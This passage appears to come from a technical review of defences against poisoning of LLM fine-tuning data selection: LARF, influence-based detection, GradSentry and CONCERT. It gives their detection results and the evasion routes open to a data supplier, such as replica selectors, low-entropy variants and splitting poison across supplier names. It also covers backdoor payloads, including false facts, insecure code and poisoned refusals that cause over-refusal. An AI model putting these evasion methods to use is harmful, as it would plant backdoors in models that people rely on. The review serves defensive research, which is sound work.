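LARF uses the same subtraction as He and colleagues, but with representations instead of gradients. On Alpaca, it took half an hour and used 18.4 gigabytes of GPU memory. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 3.5% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. This rose to 39% after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores and 18.5% after training on a random 1,000, and fell to 0% after training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores.

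Filtering real fine-tuning data helped less. With a coding dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 22% of harmful requests after LARF filtering and 28% under the random baseline. Its score on a programming test was the same in both cases. With a dataset of medical questions, the compliance rates were 28.75% and 29.25%.

LARF could do harm if the payload is over-refusal, which LESS concentrated. Its score counts similarity to refusals as a sign of safety, so a poisoned refusal should score among the safest examples in the pool. SEAL might have the same weakness if its safe dataset contained many refusals, but less so if that dataset consisted of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, as in its main tests. These are inferences from the scoring rules. The tests described here used data that nobody had adapted to either method, and Ren and colleagues leave both methods outside the scope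 of their attack. A supplier with the reference examples could build a replica of either selector, as with LESS.

### Comparing influence before and after an inversion

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (2025, revised January 2026), Li looks for training examples whose influence doesn't depend on meaning. A clean positive film review should help a model with other positive reviews and hinder it when those reviews are rewritten to mean the opposite. A backdoor example ties a trigger to a label whatever the text means, so its influence should stay strong and keep the same sign after the rewrite.

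With a single kind of inversion, the method did little better than flagging every example. It found all the poison in a test set of 1,000 film-review examples, but its precision was only 3.5%, and 3.3% of the examples were poisoned. Li then used six transformations, including swapped words, paraphrases and grammatical negation. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most across the transformations found all the poison with a precision of 66%. Flagging only examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of transformation found 91% of the poison with no false alarms.

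The first of these two rules is hard to reconcile with the original reasoning, under which the influence of poison should stay the same. Even if the detection figures are sound, it is less clear what the method detects and therefore which other payloads it would catch. Many instructions, such as recipe requests and mathematics problems, also have no obvious opposite.

Computing influence scores for 1,000 examples with a very small language model took up to four hours on an A100. At that rate, scoring the 270,000 candidates that Xia and colleagues used would take up to 45 days, while LESS needed 48 hours with a far larger model. The poisoned examples in these tests followed an earlier trigger attack and were not designed to evade the detector. A supplier who knew the transformations could use a replica to pick poisoned variants whose influence changes in the same way as a clean example's.

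### How widely a gradient spreads

The filter in Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examines the shape of each example's gradient and ignores its direction. It uses the gradient of the output layer, the same quantity that LESSER uses for selection. This gradient is a matrix, which can be split into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values σ_j of a part of the matrix, divides each by their total to get shares p_j, and computes

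entropy = −(1 / log 16) × Σ p_j log p_j

The entropy is 0 if one pattern accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. In a simplified case with four patterns, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.42, while shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues expect poison to have higher entropy because a backdoor example teaches the model both the normal task and a link between trigger and payload, which spreads its gradient over more patterns. The filter sets its cutoff at the low point between the two peaks in the score distribution, or at about 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

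The GradSentry filter found every poisoned example in all 16 tests, which paired four backdoor attacks with four question-answering datasets, using Llama-2-7B and a 10% poisoning rate. Attack success fell from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. The filter also found all the poison at rates from 1% to 90%. On one dataset, more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. When the datasets contained no poison, it kept 97% of the examples on average and 89% on its worst dataset.

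Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model of this size, so a pool of 270,000 would take 1.5 to 4 hours. An owner could score the pool before running LESS without adding much to the total computing time.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the filter works and tries to dilute the poison's gradient with ordinary task content. GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but this attacker lowers the entropy only indirectly. Zhao and colleagues describe a stronger attacker who would search for the lowest-entropy examples that still install the backdoor, and leave this for future work. A supplier could attempt a simple form of this search by generating several variants of each example and submitting the one with the best GradSentry score.

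All the attacks, including the adaptive one, also used the same payload: an invitation to click on a malicious link, added after the answer. Such a response covers two unrelated subjects, which alone may spread its gradient. A fluent refusal or a false statement doesn't combine subjects in this way. The perfect detection rate is therefore strong evidence about backdoors of this kind but weak evidence about the payloads that Ren and colleagues used.

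### Auditing suppliers with CONCERT

CONCERT consists of an audit of suppliers and a new selection rule. Neither needs labelled poisoned examples or a tool that recognises harmful content. The audit checks whether the selector has picked any supplier's examples more often than chance would explain. It uses records of where each example came from, which many owners already keep for licensing.

Let N be the number of candidates, k the number the owner keeps and n the number from one supplier. If this supplier's examples are no better or worse than the rest, the number selected follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

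P(at least x selected) = Σ C(n, j) × C(N − n, k − j) / C(N, k), summed over j from x upwards

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose five suppliers each contribute four examples, and the owner keeps five of the 20. Chance would select one example per supplier. The probability of selecting at least three from a given supplier is

(4 × 120 + 1 × 16) / 15,504 ≈ 0.032

and the probability of selecting all four is 16 / 15,504, or about 0.001.

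An owner who tests many suppliers will find some low probabilities by luck, so the audit corrects for the number of tests. Under Holm's correction, the stricter of the two it uses, the lowest of five probabilities has to be 0.01 or less for the audit to flag that supplier. The audit would flag a supplier with all four examples selected, but not one with only three selected. In 1,000 simulations that shuffled examples among suppliers at random, it raised at least one false alarm 2.9% to 5.1% of the time.

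An attacker can weaken the audit by using several names. If four suppliers had each provided one of the four examples in the illustration, the probability for each supplier would be 5/20, or 0.25, and the audit would flag none of them. Ren and colleagues measured this effect by spreading the poison over six suppliers. With Holm's correction, detection fell to 28.5% for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code. With the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the detection rates were 48.25% and 33.83%.

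Ren and colleagues point out that the audit can also flag a supplier whose data is unusually good, so they treat an alarm as a reason for review, not as proof of an attack. This matters especially for LESS, which selects heavily from whichever sources fit the target task. In the original LESS experiments, an audit would probably have flagged the Flan V2 or CoT collection, depending on the target task. An audit would also flag a single supplier behind the adapted refusals, but it might flag several honest suppliers as well.

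### Selecting by the worse of two ranks

The second part of CONCERT needs only scores. The owner already has a selector, called the anchor, which an attacker may have targeted. CONCERT converts its scores to percentile ranks, with 0 for the best candidate and 1 for the worst, and does the same for each possible partner selector. It chooses the partner whose ranks have the lowest correlation with the anchor's. Each candidate's final score is the worse of its two ranks:

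g = max(anchor rank, partner rank)

The owner keeps the k candidates with the lowest g. The table shows four candidates in an invented example.

| Candidate | Anchor rank | Partner rank | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the owner keeps two candidates, the anchor alone would choose A and D, while CONCERT chooses B and C. Candidate A looks like poison tailored to the anchor. Averaging the two ranks would penalize it less, because an excellent rank from one selector can offset a poor one from the other. For insecure code, averaging let through 7 of the 93 poisoned examples, and the worse-rank rule let through none.

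The rule guarantees that every selected candidate has a rank of t or better under both selectors, where t is the highest g among the selected candidates. So the number of poisoned examples selected can't exceed the number of poisoned examples that both selectors rank at t or better. An owner without labels doesn't know that number, and the guarantee sets no numerical limit on the poison, on E or on the harm after training.

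How much the guarantee excludes depends on t, which can be well above the budget. If the two rankings are unrelated, a share t² of the pool ranks in the top t of both, so filling a 15% budget takes t = √0.15, or about 0.39. If a small amount of poison sits at the very top of the anchor's ranking but is spread evenly among the clean examples in the partner's, about 39% of it would survive, giving an E of roughly 0.39 / 0.15 = 2.6. A low correlation between the selectors is therefore not enough, and the partner has to rank that particular payload low. Ren and colleagues likewise found that an arbitrary partner doesn't make the selection safe.

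### Results against attacks on DEITA

Both end-to-end tests of CONCERT used DEITA as the anchor. In the false-facts test, the possible partners were IFD, AlpaGasus and LESS, and the correlation rule picked AlpaGasus. In the insecure-code test, IFD was the only candidate, so the result doesn't show how well the rule chooses.

E fell from 3.59 to 0.67 against false facts and from 6.67 to 0 against insecure code. About 50 of the 500 poisoned examples containing false facts still reached training, down from about 270, and the loss of truthfulness after training shrank by 75% in a single run. Models trained on DEITA's selection wrote vulnerable code in up to 56 of 90 test cases, while those trained on CONCERT's selection wrote none in any of three runs. Their scores on general programming tasks barely changed.

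CONCERT needs one extra scoring pass once the owner has chosen a partner, and one pass per candidate partner before that. Scoring the 5,500 examples in the false-fact pool on an H100 graphics processor took 0.97 hours with AlpaGasus and 0.069 hours with DEITA, or 1.04 hours in total. At the same speed, scoring 270,000 examples with AlpaGasus would take about 48 hours.

The rule for choosing a partner is public, so Ren and colleagues also tested a supplier who knows it and picks variants with the lowest g. For insecure code, CONCERT still selected no poison, however many variants the supplier could compare. For false facts, in a pool where the original attack was weaker, E rose from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 for the anchor alone. Ren and colleagues say the main gap in their test is that the supplier could only choose among variants from a fixed generator and could not write new examples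 with both selectors in mind.

These results don't show that CONCERT protects LESS, because LESS appears in them only as a possible partner that the rule did not select. LESS proved vulnerable to an attack that used refusals, and the choice of partner would be critical in defending against it. DEITA looks like a reasonable partner because it ranked refusals low, while IFD would be a poor one. The rule could select either, because it is based only on how the two selectors being paired rank the pool as a whole.

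### Random selection, switching selectors and a private target set

The owner could also drop the anchor and either switch to the partner selector or choose examples at random. The table compares these options with CONCERT at a 15% budget. Retention is the share of the anchor's high-value clean examples that each option keeps, and the figures for random selection are the values expected by chance.

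| Selection rule | E, false facts | E, insecure code | Retention, false facts | Retention, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 | – | – |
| CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Partner alone | 0.17 | 0 | 51.4% | 60.1% |
| Random selection | 1 | 1 | 15% | 15% |

For false facts, AlpaGasus alone let in about 13 poisoned examples, fewer than CONCERT's 50, but CONCERT keeps far more of the clean data that made DEITA worth using. Another passage in the paper gives slightly different retention ranges, 88% to 96% for CONCERT and 51% to 58% for switching, but the gap is large in both.

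Switching selectors also requires guessing the payload, since DEITA resisted refusals but not insecure code, and IFD did the reverse. Suppliers who learn which selector the owner has adopted can adapt to it.

Random selection takes no compute for scoring and gives a supplier no score to optimise. It is also the only one of these options with a result for the adapted refusals that LESS favoured, and it removed nearly all of their effect on the trained model. However, a random 15% sample would still include about 75 of 500 poisoned examples, enough to install some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. The owner also loses the benefit of selection, although this benefit tends to shrink at larger budgets.

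Keeping the target set private is an option only for selectors that use one. It wouldn't change LESS's scores on clean data, and it would make a supplier's replica less accurate. Ren and colleagues don't report testing this. Even if secrecy made the replica useless, LESS would probably still keep about 28% of the poisoned refusals, as it did when the examples weren't adapted. Random selection would keep just over half as many. The owner would also have to write new target examples instead of taking them from a public benchmark.
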